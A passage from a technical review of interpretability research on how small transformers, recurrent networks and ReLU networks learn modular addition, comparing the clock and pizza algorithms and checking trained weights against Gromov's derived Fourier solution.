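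They also varied the modulus, the share of training pairs and the number of layers, and concluded that every network that generalised after training with weight decay used some version of Fourier multiplication. However, the cosine formula fit some networks better than others. It explained 95.2% to 98.5% of the variance in the logits for p = 109, and 84% to 92% in two-layer transformers. One network trained on 80% of the pairs had only two key frequencies, and the formula explained just 63.9% of its logit variance, although its loss was below 10⁻⁶.

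When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training, the networks' embeddings no longer consisted of just a few frequencies. With a dropout rate of 20%, the networks had eight or nine key frequencies, and the formula explained 71% to 74% of the variance. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks had not trained for long enough, and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation.

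### What stayed unexplained

The single-frequency formula did not fit the remaining 79 hidden units to the 85% standard. Nanda and Lieberum noted that some units are active for every input, so ReLU passes their totals on unchanged. They could not explain why this helps the network, or why the embedding contains a sixth frequency, 31, that the hidden units do not use.

A larger gap, which Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, is that the analysis identifies the waves entering and leaving the hidden layer but doesn't explain how the layer's ReLU units turn one into the other. The algebra by which squaring yields products does not apply to ReLU. Nanda and colleagues calculated the units' outputs for all 12,769 input pairs and confirmed that the products are present. This is a complete check for p = 113, but it does not explain why the units'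 weights produce those outputs or predict what other weights would produce. Yip and colleagues later explained the conversion for transformers with constant attention by showing that the sum over hidden units approximates an integral.

The analysis also doesn't explain why this network learned the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When the modulus is prime, no nonzero frequency has a built-in advantage. Suppose we rename every number x as 2x modulo 113. The addition table keeps its form, because 2a + 2b = 2(a+b), but a wave that had frequency 28 under the old names has frequency 14 under the new ones. Multiplying by other numbers turns any nonzero frequency into any other. One-hot inputs contain no information about the names, so the choice must come from chance, either in the starting weights or in the selection of training pairs. He et al. trace it to the starting weights in their two-layer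 networks, where frequencies compete within each hidden unit during training.

### The same strategy in a recurrent network

This strategy does not require attention. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on the same task, again with p = 113 and 30% of the pairs. A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each one. This one's state had 256 numbers, and the network used tanh, a smooth function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. The test loss reached zero after about 4,000 steps.

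Six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) dominated the embedding, every state and the output weights. The output matrix needed 12 components for perfect accuracy, two for each frequency, just as the transformer needed ten for its five frequencies. Rangamani also compared the final state with the waves that Fourier multiplication requires. For each frequency, a combination of cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) matched the relevant part of the state with a relative error between 0.3% and 1.7%.

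Removing any single frequency from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing several at once did more damage:

| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 47 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 6.2% |
| All six | 0.885% |

The final figure is 1 in 113, the rate of random guessing. The high accuracy after a single removal is consistent with the transformer results because Nanda and colleagues measured loss, which rises as soon as the right answer's lead shrinks. Accuracy falls only when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

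Rangamani found the same kind of structure in other runs, with six to eight frequencies, when training on between 30% and 70% of the pairs. Components matched frequencies cleanly only at the output; in the embedding, the largest component mixed frequencies 47 and 29. The fits also show that the final state contains the waves in a+b, but not how the tanh units multiply waves to produce them. Yip and colleagues identified a similar gap for ReLU.

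Rangamani contrasts these few frequencies with theoretical constructions that use every frequency, but does not establish what in training causes the difference. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) later constructed exact weights that let recurrent networks with squared units add a sequence of numbers one at a time. They found partial evidence that trained networks develop a similar structure.

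## How do the clock and pizza algorithms differ, and how can one tell which a network uses?

In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered, the attention layer did part of the clock algorithm's multiplication. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) prevented this by holding the attention weights constant. The network still learned modular addition, but its logits no longer fitted the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues worked out a second algorithm that fits the logits and named it the pizza.

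### Two networks that differ in attention

*The Clock and the Pizza* trains its two main networks to add modulo p = 59, using 80% of the 3,481 cells in the addition table. The networks are one-layer transformers with vectors of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 ReLU units. The input is a and b, without an equals sign, and the logits come from the position of b.

Model B has ordinary attention. In Model A, every attention weight is fixed at 1, so the attention layer can only add the transformed vectors of a and b. Apart from a bypass, Model A therefore just adds two embeddings and passes the sum through a layer of ReLU units.

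Model A turned out to be the pizza and Model B the clock. (One sentence of the paper swaps the labels by mistake.)

### Adding angles or averaging points

Both algorithms place a and b on a circle, at the angles w_k a and w_k b. The clock then multiplies their coordinates to get the point at the sum of the two angles, and compares that point with each candidate c, which gives the logit cos(w_k(a+b−c)). The pizza takes an average where the clock multiplies:

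1. Take the midpoint of the two points.
2. Double the angle of the midpoint's direction, keeping its distance from the centre.
3. Compare the result with each candidate as in the clock. The logit is |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

The extra factor in the pizza's logit comes from the midpoint. Two standard identities give the sum of two cosines and the sum of two sines:

cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x−y)/2) · cos((x+y)/2)

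sin x + sin y = 2 cos((x−y)/2) · sin((x+y)/2)

Setting x = w_k a and y = w_k b and halving both sums gives the midpoint:

cos(w_k(a−b)/2) · (cos(w_k(a+b)/2), sin(w_k(a+b)/2))

The bracketed term is a point on the circle, at half the angle the network needs. The factor in front depends only on a−b. It is 1 or −1 when the two points coincide and approaches zero as they move towards opposite sides of the circle.

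When the factor is negative, the midpoint lies 180 degrees away from the half-angle. This doesn't change the answer, because doubling the angle turns the extra 180 degrees into a full turn. All pairs with the same answer therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. Each answer has two opposite slices of the disc around its line, which give the pizza algorithm its name.

### An example on a twelve-hour dial

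On an ordinary clock dial, p = 12 and k = 1, so each hour is 30 degrees. To add 10 and 3, the clock algorithm adds 300 and 90 degrees. The result is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, so the answer is 1.

The midpoint of the points for 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling 15 gives 30 degrees, so the pizza algorithm also gives 1. The pair 5 and 8 has the same answer, but its midpoint is on the opposite side of the dial, at 195 degrees. Doubling that gives 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees.

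The pizza fails for 1 and 7. These hours are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial, which has no direction, and all twelve logits are zero. The pairs 2 and 8 and 3 and 9 have the same midpoint, although the three answers are 8, 10 and 0. The table compares four pairs whose answer is 8:

| Pair | Angle between the points | Distance factor | Clock margin | Pizza margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
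| 4 and 4 | 0° | 1 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| 3 and 5 | 60° | 0.866 | 0.134 | 0.116 |
| 2 and 6 | 120° | 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.067 |
| 1 and 7 | 180° | 0 | 0.134 | 0 |

When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so in exact arithmetic the pizza formula gives the right answer for every pair. The margin can still be very small. For p = 59, the worst pairs have a distance factor of 0.027, and a slight error in the weights is enough to give a wrong answer the highest score.

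### Doubling an angle with absolute values

The clock has to multiply its inputs, whereas the pizza can manage with absolute values. Suppose the midpoint is at distance r from the centre and at angle t, so its coordinates are r cos t and r sin t. The difference of their absolute values is

r(|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ r cos 2t

The two sides are equal whenever t is a multiple of 45 degrees, and for r = 1 they never differ by more than 0.17. They always have the same sign, because cos 2t = (|cos t| − |sin t|)(|cos t| + |sin t|) and the second factor lies between 1 and √2. Doing the same with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives an approximation to r sin 2t. A pair of ReLU units can compute each absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

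For 10 and 3 on the dial, the midpoint has coordinates 0.250 and 0.067. The first difference is 0.183, and the difference with the axes turned is 0.095. The logit for an answer c is the first difference times cos(w_k c) plus the second times sin(w_k c). This is 0.206 for the right answer, 1, and 0.183 and 0.174 for the neighbouring answers, 0 and 2. The approximation shifts the doubled angle by up to about 3 degrees, which hardly matters when the hours are 30 degrees apart. It would matter more for p = 59, where neighbouring answers are only 6 degrees apart.

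Trained networks use more terms. Zhong and colleagues examined a network with two ReLU layers and no attention, and found 44 hidden units used for its largest circle. They calculated the weighted sum of these units that feeds one direction of the output, for points at angle t on the unit circle. The sum was close to 8 cos(2t + 2), with angles in radians, a wave in the doubled angle.

The distance factor would appear even if the network doubled the angle in some other way. Any weighted sum of the sines and cosines of a and b at frequency k has cos(w_k(a−b)/2) as a factor if it gives a and b the same weights. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues identify the pizza algorithm by its logits rather than by a particular set of weights.

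### Gradients and correct logits

*The Clock and the Pizza* first presents gradients as evidence against a clock in Model A. The gradient of a logit with respect to a's embedding lists how fast the logit changes as each number in that embedding changes. In the pizza, the logit depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients for a and b are identical. In the clock, the effect of a small change to a's embedding depends on b, so the gradients generally differ.

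Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients, so 100% means they always point the same way. Zhong and colleagues averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c and got 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

Model A's gradient symmetry is good evidence that it doesn't use the clock algorithm, but weak evidence that it uses the pizza algorithm, because a network that can only add its two embeddings will have nearly symmetric gradients whatever it learns. Model B isn't a perfect clock on this measure, because its average similarity isn't zero. If we write the clock's logit as products of coordinates, the similarity at frequency k is cos(w_k(a−b)), which averages zero over all pairs.

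The logits for correct answers are more informative about the pizza algorithm. At the correct answer, cos(w_k(a+b−c)) equals 1, so a clock gives every correct answer the same logit, while a pizza's logit still depends on the distance factor and is lower for pairs that are nearly opposite on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues arranged Model A's correct logits in rows by a−b, the values within each row were roughly equal, but Model B's showed no such pattern.

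They turned this observation into a measure called distance irrelevance. For each distance, they calculated the standard deviation of the correct logits over the 59 pairs with that distance. They then divided the average of these standard deviations by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the distance almost determines the correct logit, and a value near 1 means that the distance explains almost none of the logit's variation.

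Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. If the spread is similar at every distance, the distance accounts for about 97% of the variance in Model A's correct logits and 28% in Model B's.

When the two measures disagree, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to identify a pizza and gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock. They describe distance irrelevance below 0.4 as typical of pizzas and above 0.4 as typical of clocks.

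### One circle at a time

A trained network adds the logits from several circles with different frequencies, so their patterns overlap. To separate them, Zhong and colleagues kept only two principal components of the embedding at a time. Principal components are the directions in which the embedding vectors vary most. In both models the leading components came in pairs, and each pair formed a circle.

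With one circle left, they compared all of Model A's logits, for wrong answers as well as right ones, with the two formulas:

| Frequency k | Variance explained by the pizza | Variance explained by the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 99.18% | 75.41% |
| 3 | 99.18% | 75.62% |
| 44 | 99.28% | 75.38% |

An exact pizza would produce a figure similar to the clock's 75%, so that figure is not evidence for the clock. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial logits from the pizza formula and found that clock waves explained 81% of their variance. Pizza waves likewise explained 81% of the variance in artificial clock logits. The two overlap this much because their formulas contain the same wave in a+b−c and differ only in its height. The evidence for the pizza is therefore the remaining quarter of the variance, which its formula explains and the clock's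 does not.

Accuracy with a single circle was also consistent with the formulas. Using only its largest circle, Model A answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances. Model B's accuracy with one circle did not depend on the distance.

For frequency 17, the worst pairs are 26 apart, with a distance factor of 0.027. The same pairs have a factor of 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44, so the other circles still favour the right answer. Zhong and colleagues report that Model A reached 91.4% with all three circles, though a footnote gives 99.7% without explaining the difference. Model B reached 100% with three.

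With a single circle, Model B's correct logits varied with a+b, although the clock formula makes them constant. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the last step, comparing the summed angle with the candidates, becomes inaccurate once the other circles are removed. Pairs with the same sum would then have the same error.

### Accompanying pizzas

Besides these three circles, Model A's embedding contained three weaker ones, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. Each had twice the frequency of one of the main circles (modulo 59). They provide a correction for the pairs that the main circles handle worst.

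Doubling the frequency brings opposite points together. On the dial, 1 and 7 are opposite at frequency 1, but at frequency 2 both lie at 60 degrees, so their midpoint is on the rim. The network then gives the midpoint a negative weight, which favours the opposite direction. That is 240 degrees, the position of hour 8, and 1 + 7 is indeed 8. In general, the accompanying circle adds this to the logit of c:

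−cos(w_k(a−b)) · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

Here k is still the frequency of the main circle. For opposite points, w_k(a−b) is 180 degrees and the first factor is +1, so the right answer gets the full height of the wave. For points close together, the factor is near −1, so the accompanying circle lowers the right answer's logit. The three accompanying circles are useful as a correction but reached only 16.7% accuracy without the main ones.

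The correction doesn't need a nonlinear step, because the product above equals −½cos(w_k(2a−c)) − ½cos(w_k(2b−c)), which is a function of a plus a function of b. Gromov's random phases cancel waves of this kind, but in the pizza algorithm they are useful if they have a minus sign and the right amplitude.

A correction of moderate height is enough. If the accompanying wave is 0.4 times as high as the main one, the combined height of the wave in a+b−c varies between 0.40 and 0.71, depending on the distance, whereas with the pizza alone it varies between 0 and 1. The correction reduces the margin for close pairs but gives opposite pairs a margin, which they lack with the pizza alone.

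In Model A, the formula explained 97.2% to 97.7% of the variance in the logits of each isolated accompanying circle. But removing these circles lowered the trained network's accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. In another network with constant attention, removing an accompanying circle after 600 training steps lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the accompanying circles form early in training to compensate for weaknesses in the main circles, and that weight decay later shrinks the accompanying ones. They used a strong weight decay of 2.

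Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with constant attention and a weight decay of only 0.01, and the correction mattered more in these networks. In the one they examined most closely, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the complete logits, while the pizza formula explained only 86%. They then split ReLU into a linear part and an absolute-value part, using ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the absolute-value part's contribution, while the clock formula explained 85%.

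The difference came mainly from weaker waves in the hidden units at twice the main frequency, which add a term of the same form as the accompanying pizza. In about 84% of the hidden units across the 151 networks, the second-strongest frequency was twice the main one. This correction removes much of the dependence on distance, so a network can use the pizza algorithm and still have logits that look like a clock's. The lower weight decay may explain why the correction was stronger here than in Model A, though Yip and colleagues did not test this.

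### From pizza to clock

Models A and B are the two ends of a scale. To study the networks in between, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate α between 0 and 1 and replaced each attention weight by

α · (the ordinary weight) + (1 − α)

Setting α = 0 gives Model A's constant attention, and setting α = 1 gives Model B's ordinary attention. They trained one-layer networks with random values of α, first using vectors of 128 numbers and then vectors of 32 to 512 numbers. For the main comparison, they kept the networks that had clear circles in the embedding and answered every held-out pair correctly.

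These networks mostly used the pizza algorithm when their attention rates were low, and those with high rates mostly used the clock algorithm. The change was fairly sharp, but some networks had intermediate scores. Zhong and colleagues suggest that such a network may use the clock algorithm for some of its circles and the pizza algorithm for others.

Wider networks needed a higher attention rate before the clock algorithm became dominant. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network makes its linear layers more capable, while each attention weight is still a single number. This explanation fits the trend, but they did not test it separately.

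The same shift appeared in networks that used the smoother activation function GeLU instead of ReLU, in networks with an equals sign added to the input, and in networks with separate embeddings for a and b.

A network with full attention can learn the clock, but it does not always do so. After several attempts at a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues found one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%, which makes it a pizza by both measures. They also tracked a network with full attention during training and saw a pizza-like pattern early on that gradually disappeared.

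Removing attention doesn't guarantee that a network will use the pizza algorithm. In some of their networks without attention, Zhong and colleagues concatenated the two embeddings instead of adding them, so the first layer had separate weights for a and b, as in Gromov's network. These networks generally had very high distance irrelevance. Their correct logits resembled the clock's pattern but didn't quite match it, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain them.

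Separate weights are probably not the whole reason. Plain networks that embedded a and b separately and then added the embeddings could also have treated the two inputs differently, yet they behaved much like networks with a shared embedding.

### Networks without clear circles

The clean shift from pizza to clock describes only the minority of trained networks that passed the test for circles. The share that passed was 34.31% for one-layer networks, and 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% for networks with two, three and four layers. The boundary between pizzas and clocks was noisier when Zhong and colleagues plotted all the one-layer networks that had reached full accuracy.

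Zhong and colleagues' test, called circularity, uses the first four principal components of the embedding. It measures the share of each component that belongs to its strongest single frequency, then averages the four shares. A network passes at 99.5% or above, and Models A and B both scored about 99.8%. In the networks that failed, the components formed straight lines or looping three-dimensional patterns. Zhong and colleagues called these networks non-circular and left their algorithms for later work.

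Many of these networks may have been using ordinary waves. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found the same kind of loops in a network for p = 91. Two principal components that both had frequency 8 formed a circle. Plotting a component with frequency 35 against one with frequency 8 produced a Lissajous curve, the looping figure traced by two waves of different frequencies. The loops appeared because the plot combined one component from each of two different circles.

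McCracken and colleagues consider this a full answer to the puzzle of non-circular embeddings, but it explains the non-circular plots better than the low circularity scores. The circularity metric scores each component separately, so a pure wave scores high whatever it is plotted against. A component scores low only if it mixes frequencies. This can happen without a new algorithm, because principal components can blend two circles of nearly equal size, as they did in Rangamani's recurrent network. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) uses the Fourier transform to find circles, on the grounds that it reveals them better than principal components do.

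So the 34.31% is the share of networks with clean principal components, and the share that compute with waves could be much higher. Most of the networks without clean components have not been tested to see whether they use the clock or the pizza algorithm.

### Using the measures on other networks

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) applied gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance to many newly trained networks for p = 59. They calculated gradient symmetricity over all 59³ choices of a, b and c instead of a sample of 100. The scores of networks with constant attention overlapped substantially with those of networks with ordinary attention. Gradient symmetricity separated the two groups better than distance irrelevance did, but neither measure always separated them.

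This shows that one cannot reliably infer a network's architecture from the scores. It is weaker evidence against using them to identify an algorithm, since a network with ordinary attention can learn the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also make a stronger objection, that the clock and the pizza are not really two algorithms.

Sager and colleagues measured distance irrelevance in plain ReLU networks trained for p = 31 with several learning rules. In their main comparison, every network scored between 0.976 and 0.990. They also found that adding pizza waves to clock waves raised the explained variance by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for artificial pizza logits. Together, these results make it very unlikely that the networks use the pizza algorithm.

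A distance irrelevance near 1 doesn't establish that a network uses the clock algorithm, because random noise in the correct logits would also give a value near 1. In the networks that Sager and colleagues trained with the standard learning rule, clock waves explained only 57% of the variance in the logits. A test on held-out pairs gives better evidence of a clock. They fitted the clock formula to the logits on the training pairs, and the fitted formula, without the network, answered all the held-out pairs correctly.

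## How closely do trained weights match the derived ones?

The clock and pizza formulas describe a network's logits. Gromov's formulas specify the weights themselves, so one can check them against a trained network unit by unit. However, most of the trained networks described so far differ from the one he had in mind when he derived them:

| | Gromov | Nanda and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | He and colleagues |
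|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Plain, separate lists for a and b | One-layer transformer | One-layer transformer, constant or ordinary attention | Plain, one list for both inputs |
| Activation | Squaring | ReLU | ReLU | ReLU |
| Loss | Mean squared error | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy |
| Training method | Gradient descent, with AdamW for comparison | AdamW | AdamW | AdamW |
| Weight decay | None in the main runs | 1 | 2 | 2 in the run with held-out pairs |
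| Modulus p | 97 | 113 | 59 | 23 |
| Share of pairs used in training | About half | 30% | 80% | 100%, or 75% in the run with held-out pairs |

The transformer described earlier was trained with cross-entropy loss. Gromov's networks allow the most direct comparison because he is the only one of the four who mainly trained squared units, which his derivation assumes.

Transformers are the hardest to compare with the derived solution. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, attention can combine a with b before the hidden layer, so a hidden unit has no separate input lists with phases φ1 and φ2, and the evidence on the phase condition is indirect. If a unit's output list were out of phase with its wave in a+b, the unit would contribute a shifted wave in a+b−c, and random shifts across units would make these waves cancel. But the logits fit large, unshifted waves, so most units must be at least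 roughly in phase.

### Gromov's own trained networks

Gromov trained networks of squared units from random weights and checked whether they learned the features in his formulas. While a network was only fitting its training pairs, its weights had no periodic structure. Waves formed later, around the time accuracy on the held-out pairs rose. By the end of training, the lists of weights were approximately cosines with a whole number of cycles. Networks with more than (p−1)/2 hidden units contained several copies of the same wave at different phases, as the derived solution does. Different training methods and loss functions gave the same kind of features.

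He then calculated φ1 + φ2 − φ3 for each unit, which is zero in the derived solution. In a network with random weights, all values would be equally likely. In the trained networks, the values clustered strongly around zero, and more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent.

Gromov measured how wave-like the input weights are with the inverse participation ratio, a measure of concentration used in physics. For each unit, dividing the squared size of each Fourier component of the input weights by the sum of all the squared sizes gives that component's share. The ratio is the sum of the squared shares. It is 1 if one component has the whole total, 0.5 if two components split it equally, and about 0.01 if 97 do. A pure cosine can score below 1 because the transform may split it between two components, so the trained weights' score should be compared with that of the derived weights.

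In a run with AdamW, the average ratio rose slowly at first, then faster from about the time of grokking. It kept rising after test accuracy reached 100%, then levelled off below the value for the derived weights. Gromov attributes the remaining gap to noise, meaning small amounts of other frequencies still in the lists. More training and data narrow the gap.

The ratio and the phase measurement test different parts of the formulas. A unit with three pure waves would have a perfect ratio even if its φ3 were wrong, and a unit with noisy lists could still satisfy the phase condition. Both measure only how closely the weights resemble the formulas, so they cannot show whether the network needs the part of its weights that does not fit.

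The trained networks also reached full accuracy at smaller widths than the derived weights with random phases. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) measured the accuracy of the derived weights at several widths for p = 97, averaging over 40 random draws of the phases. With squared units, accuracy was 61.5% at a width of 32, 95.6% at 64 and 99.97% at 128. The exact solution with nine units per frequency would need 432 units for this modulus, but accuracy was already 100% to two decimal places at 192, so a network can give the right answers while its unwanted waves are still far from zero.

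Gromov attributes the trained networks' advantage to their phases. Training can adjust the phases of all the units together, so the unwanted waves cancel better than with independent random phases. This could also explain why a network trained by gradient descent did not have the weak extra peaks that the derived weights left in the logit of candidate 6. The trained weights thus depart from the formulas in two ways with opposite effects, because their waves are less pure but their phases are better coordinated.

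### One hidden unit in a larger model

A network can also learn Gromov's waves as part of a larger task. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that assign numbers to letters and end in a sum modulo 59. For example, a sequence might set b to 17 and end in b + 19, for which the answer is 36. The attention layers look up the number assigned to each letter, and a single hidden layer does the addition. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the part of the network that adds, it gave the right answer for all but two of the 3,481 pairs of numbers (99.94%).

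They then examined the total input to each hidden unit, before the activation function. For unit 70, a plot of this total over every pair of network inputs looked nearly identical to a plot of Gromov's sum of two cosines with frequency 11.

This evidence covers only one unit and relies on a comparison by eye. In this model, attention gives the hidden layer little more than the sum of one vector for a and one for b, so any unit's total would be close to a function of a plus a function of b. The match also indicates that both functions are cosines of the same frequency. It does not test the unit's output list, and the phase condition cannot be checked without φ3.

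### All 512 units of a ReLU network

He and colleagues compared the full lists of input and output weights across a plain network of 512 ReLU units with p = 23. Every unit had a single dominant frequency, which was the same in its input and output weights. All 11 frequencies occurred, each in about 47 units on average. In the units they plotted individually, a fitted cosine matched the learned weights almost perfectly.

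Because both inputs share one list in this network, φ1 equals φ2, and the phase condition becomes φ3 = 2φ1. When He and colleagues plotted each unit's output phase against twice its input phase, the points lay on the line where the two are equal.

The derived solution also requires phases that make the unwanted waves cancel. To test this, He et al. took the units of one frequency, multiplied their input phases by 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, and averaged the cosines and sines of the resulting angles. All the averages were close to zero, as expected if the phases are spread evenly around the circle.

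The cancellation depends on the multiples 2 and 4. If φ1 and φ2 both equal φ, and φ3 equals 2φ, the leftover phases of the eight unwanted waves are 2φ, −2φ, 4φ or zero. When the averages for 2φ and 4φ are zero and the units have equal heights, six of the eight waves cancel. The other two, in 2a−c and 2b−c, remain, so the output is the flawed indicator function described earlier.

The learned waves had nearly equal amplitudes across units, in both the input and output weights. Gromov's formulas give every wave the same amplitude. If the amplitudes were unequal, a few large units could contribute unwanted waves that the others are too small to cancel.

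ReLU networks can match the derived formulas more closely than networks of squared units do. He et al. report that training with squared units is often unstable, because a few units whose phases happen to start well aligned outgrow the rest. When Swaroop trained networks of 256 squared units with weight decay, about 47% of the units ended with input weights near zero. Both set-ups differed from Gromov's, which used a different loss and no weight decay.

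These measurements come from the run trained on the complete addition table. In the separate run with 25% of the pairs held out, a similar single-frequency pattern emerged after weight decay had removed most of the other frequencies. The network was also very wide for such a small modulus, and He and colleagues expect the phases to spread evenly only when there are many units.

Even in this set-up, ReLU units do not keep perfectly pure waves. He et al. started each unit with one pure frequency k. During training, small waves appeared in the input lists at 3k, 5k and higher odd multiples, and in the output lists at 2k, 3k and other multiples. They calculated that the push towards the r-th multiple shrinks roughly as 1/r², so the higher multiples stay small.

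### Input weights shaped like square waves

Swaroop found a much larger departure from cosines in another plain network, with 256 ReLU units, p = 97 and separate lists for a and b. Swaroop trained it on 30% of the pairs with a weight decay of 1, and repeated the training with 15 random seeds.

In most respects, the trained weights matched the derived solution. Most units had strongly periodic input lists, and in each of those units all three lists had the same dominant frequency. Their output phases agreed almost perfectly with φ1 + φ2 (circular correlation 0.9986, where 1 is perfect agreement). Switching off the remaining units changed accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points on average.

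The input lists, however, were approximately square waves rather than smooth ones. Most of the weights lay near one of two values, one positive and one negative, with intermediate values only where the sign changed. In the ReLU networks, about 68% of the input weights were close to one of these two extremes, compared with 27% to 43% in networks with four other activation functions, excluding the dead squared units.

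The trained weights only approximate a square wave, and their shape lies between a square wave and a cosine. A perfect square wave of frequency k is a sum of cosines at k, 3k, 5k and so on, where those at 3k and 5k are 1/3 and 1/5 as high as the one at k. In the widest trained networks, these proportions were 0.22 and 0.07, and for other multiples of k they were 0.04 to 0.06.

Swaroop also reports a highly significant statistical test showing that the fit of a square wave, relative to that of a cosine, is better in periodic units than in non-periodic ones. This is a weaker result than showing that square waves fit the periodic units better than cosines do.

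He and colleagues also saw small waves at the multiples 3k and 5k in their input lists. Their near-cosines and Swaroop's near-square waves may be mild and strong forms of the same distortion. The two set-ups differ in modulus, training data and whether the inputs share weights, among other things. The modulus probably doesn't explain the difference in distortion, because Swaroop found similar shapes for moduli from 61 to 149.

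The weights may take this shape because it suits ReLU. Swaroop built ReLU networks from random phases that satisfied the phase condition, and compared cosine input lists with perfect square waves, keeping cosines for the output lists. At a width of 64, the square waves gave 44.5% accuracy and the cosines 36.5%. At 256, the square waves gave 98.5% and the cosines 97.9%. With squared units the cosines did better, reaching 95.6% at a width of 64, against 80.2% for the square waves. Swaroop suggests that training moves the weights towards whichever shape works better. These results are consistent with that, but they come from constructed networks and do not show what drives the weights during training.

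### Replacing trained weights with ideal waves

Swaroop also replaced all 291 trained weights in each hidden unit with new ones built from four numbers taken from that unit: the dominant frequency of the list for a, and the phase of the dominant wave in each of the three lists. The new lists were square waves for the inputs and a cosine for the outputs. Swaroop set all heights to 1 and all biases to zero.

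The most striking results came from networks trained on partly wrong answers. Swaroop gave some of the training pairs a random wrong label, trained the networks as before, and tested them on held-out pairs. The table shows average accuracy over 15 runs, before and after the replacement:

| Wrong labels in training | Trained network | Cosines throughout | Square-wave inputs, cosine outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
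| 0% | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.92% |
| 10% | 55.18% | 99.37% | 99.45% |
| 20% | 5.23% | 98.15% | 98.47% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 94.32% | 95.82% |

A network trained with 30% of its labels wrong scored below the roughly 1% expected from random guessing on held-out pairs. When its weights were replaced with ideal waves at the same frequencies and phases, it answered 95.8% of those pairs correctly.

When Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights, accuracy was about 1 in 97, the rate of guessing. The trained weights must therefore contain suitable phases, even in networks that fail the task. Replacing everything with cosines recovered nearly as much accuracy as the ideal waves did, so the experiment is much stronger evidence for the phase condition than for square waves.

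The procedure imposes one frequency per unit and equal wave heights, both taken from prior knowledge of the solution, so the result does not show that the failing network was adding with these waves. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. A more cautious reading is that the frequencies and phases are present, but the rest of the weights prevent them from determining the answer.

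The networks without wrong labels test Gromov's explanation for why training beats random phases. At a width of 256 with ReLU units, cosine weights with random phases reached 97.93% accuracy, while cosine weights of the same shape and height with the trained network's frequencies and phases reached 99.96%. Swaroop found that the choice of frequencies made no difference in the random-phase networks as long as they were evenly distributed, so most of the improvement probably comes from the phases.

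Swaroop also applied the replacement early in training, when a network had just reached 99% accuracy on its training pairs. The network got almost none of the held-out pairs right, but the version with square-wave inputs got 85.2%. This result is harder to interpret because, in the three runs that Swaroop examined in detail, no ReLU unit yet counted as strongly periodic, and the dominant frequencies of the three lists agreed in only 16% of units. When the procedure kept the learned heights and biases, accuracy was 55.2%, so those parts of the weights still lowered accuracy at this stage.

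The replacement failed for networks with tanh activations. The trained networks reached 99.6% accuracy, and about 251 of their 256 units were strongly periodic, but the version with ideal waves scored only 0.8%. Periodic weights and correct answers are therefore not enough to show that a network uses the derived solution. In the tanh networks, φ3 was close to φ1 + φ2 in some units and half a turn away from it in others. In the derived solution, a half-turn error would invert the wanted wave, so these units would lower the right answer's logit. Swaroop left open how the trained tanh networks avoid this.

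## How does a ReLU layer do the work of squaring?

Trained ReLU networks have nearly the weights and phases that Gromov derived, even though his algebra applies only to units that square their input. This is because part of the ReLU function does much the same job as squaring, and the phases cancel the rest.

### The even half of ReLU

As in the account of the pizza networks, ReLU splits into two halves:

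ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2

The linear half, x/2, is an odd function, meaning it changes sign when x does. The other half, |x|/2, has the same value for x and −x, so it is even, like squaring.

Take a unit that satisfies the phase condition φ3 = φ1 + φ2, and add 180 degrees to both φ1 and φ2. Both input lists change sign, so the unit's total goes from x to −x. But φ3 moves by 360 degrees, which leaves the output list as it was. A network that contains both versions of the unit multiplies the same output weight by

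ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

The linear halves have cancelled. The network does not need exact pairs for this, as long as its phases spread evenly round the circle.

To see how the even half produces a wave in a+b, suppose that both inputs have the same phase φ. The unit's total is then

cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + φ) = 2 cos(w_k(a−b)/2) · cos u, where u = w_k(a+b)/2 + φ

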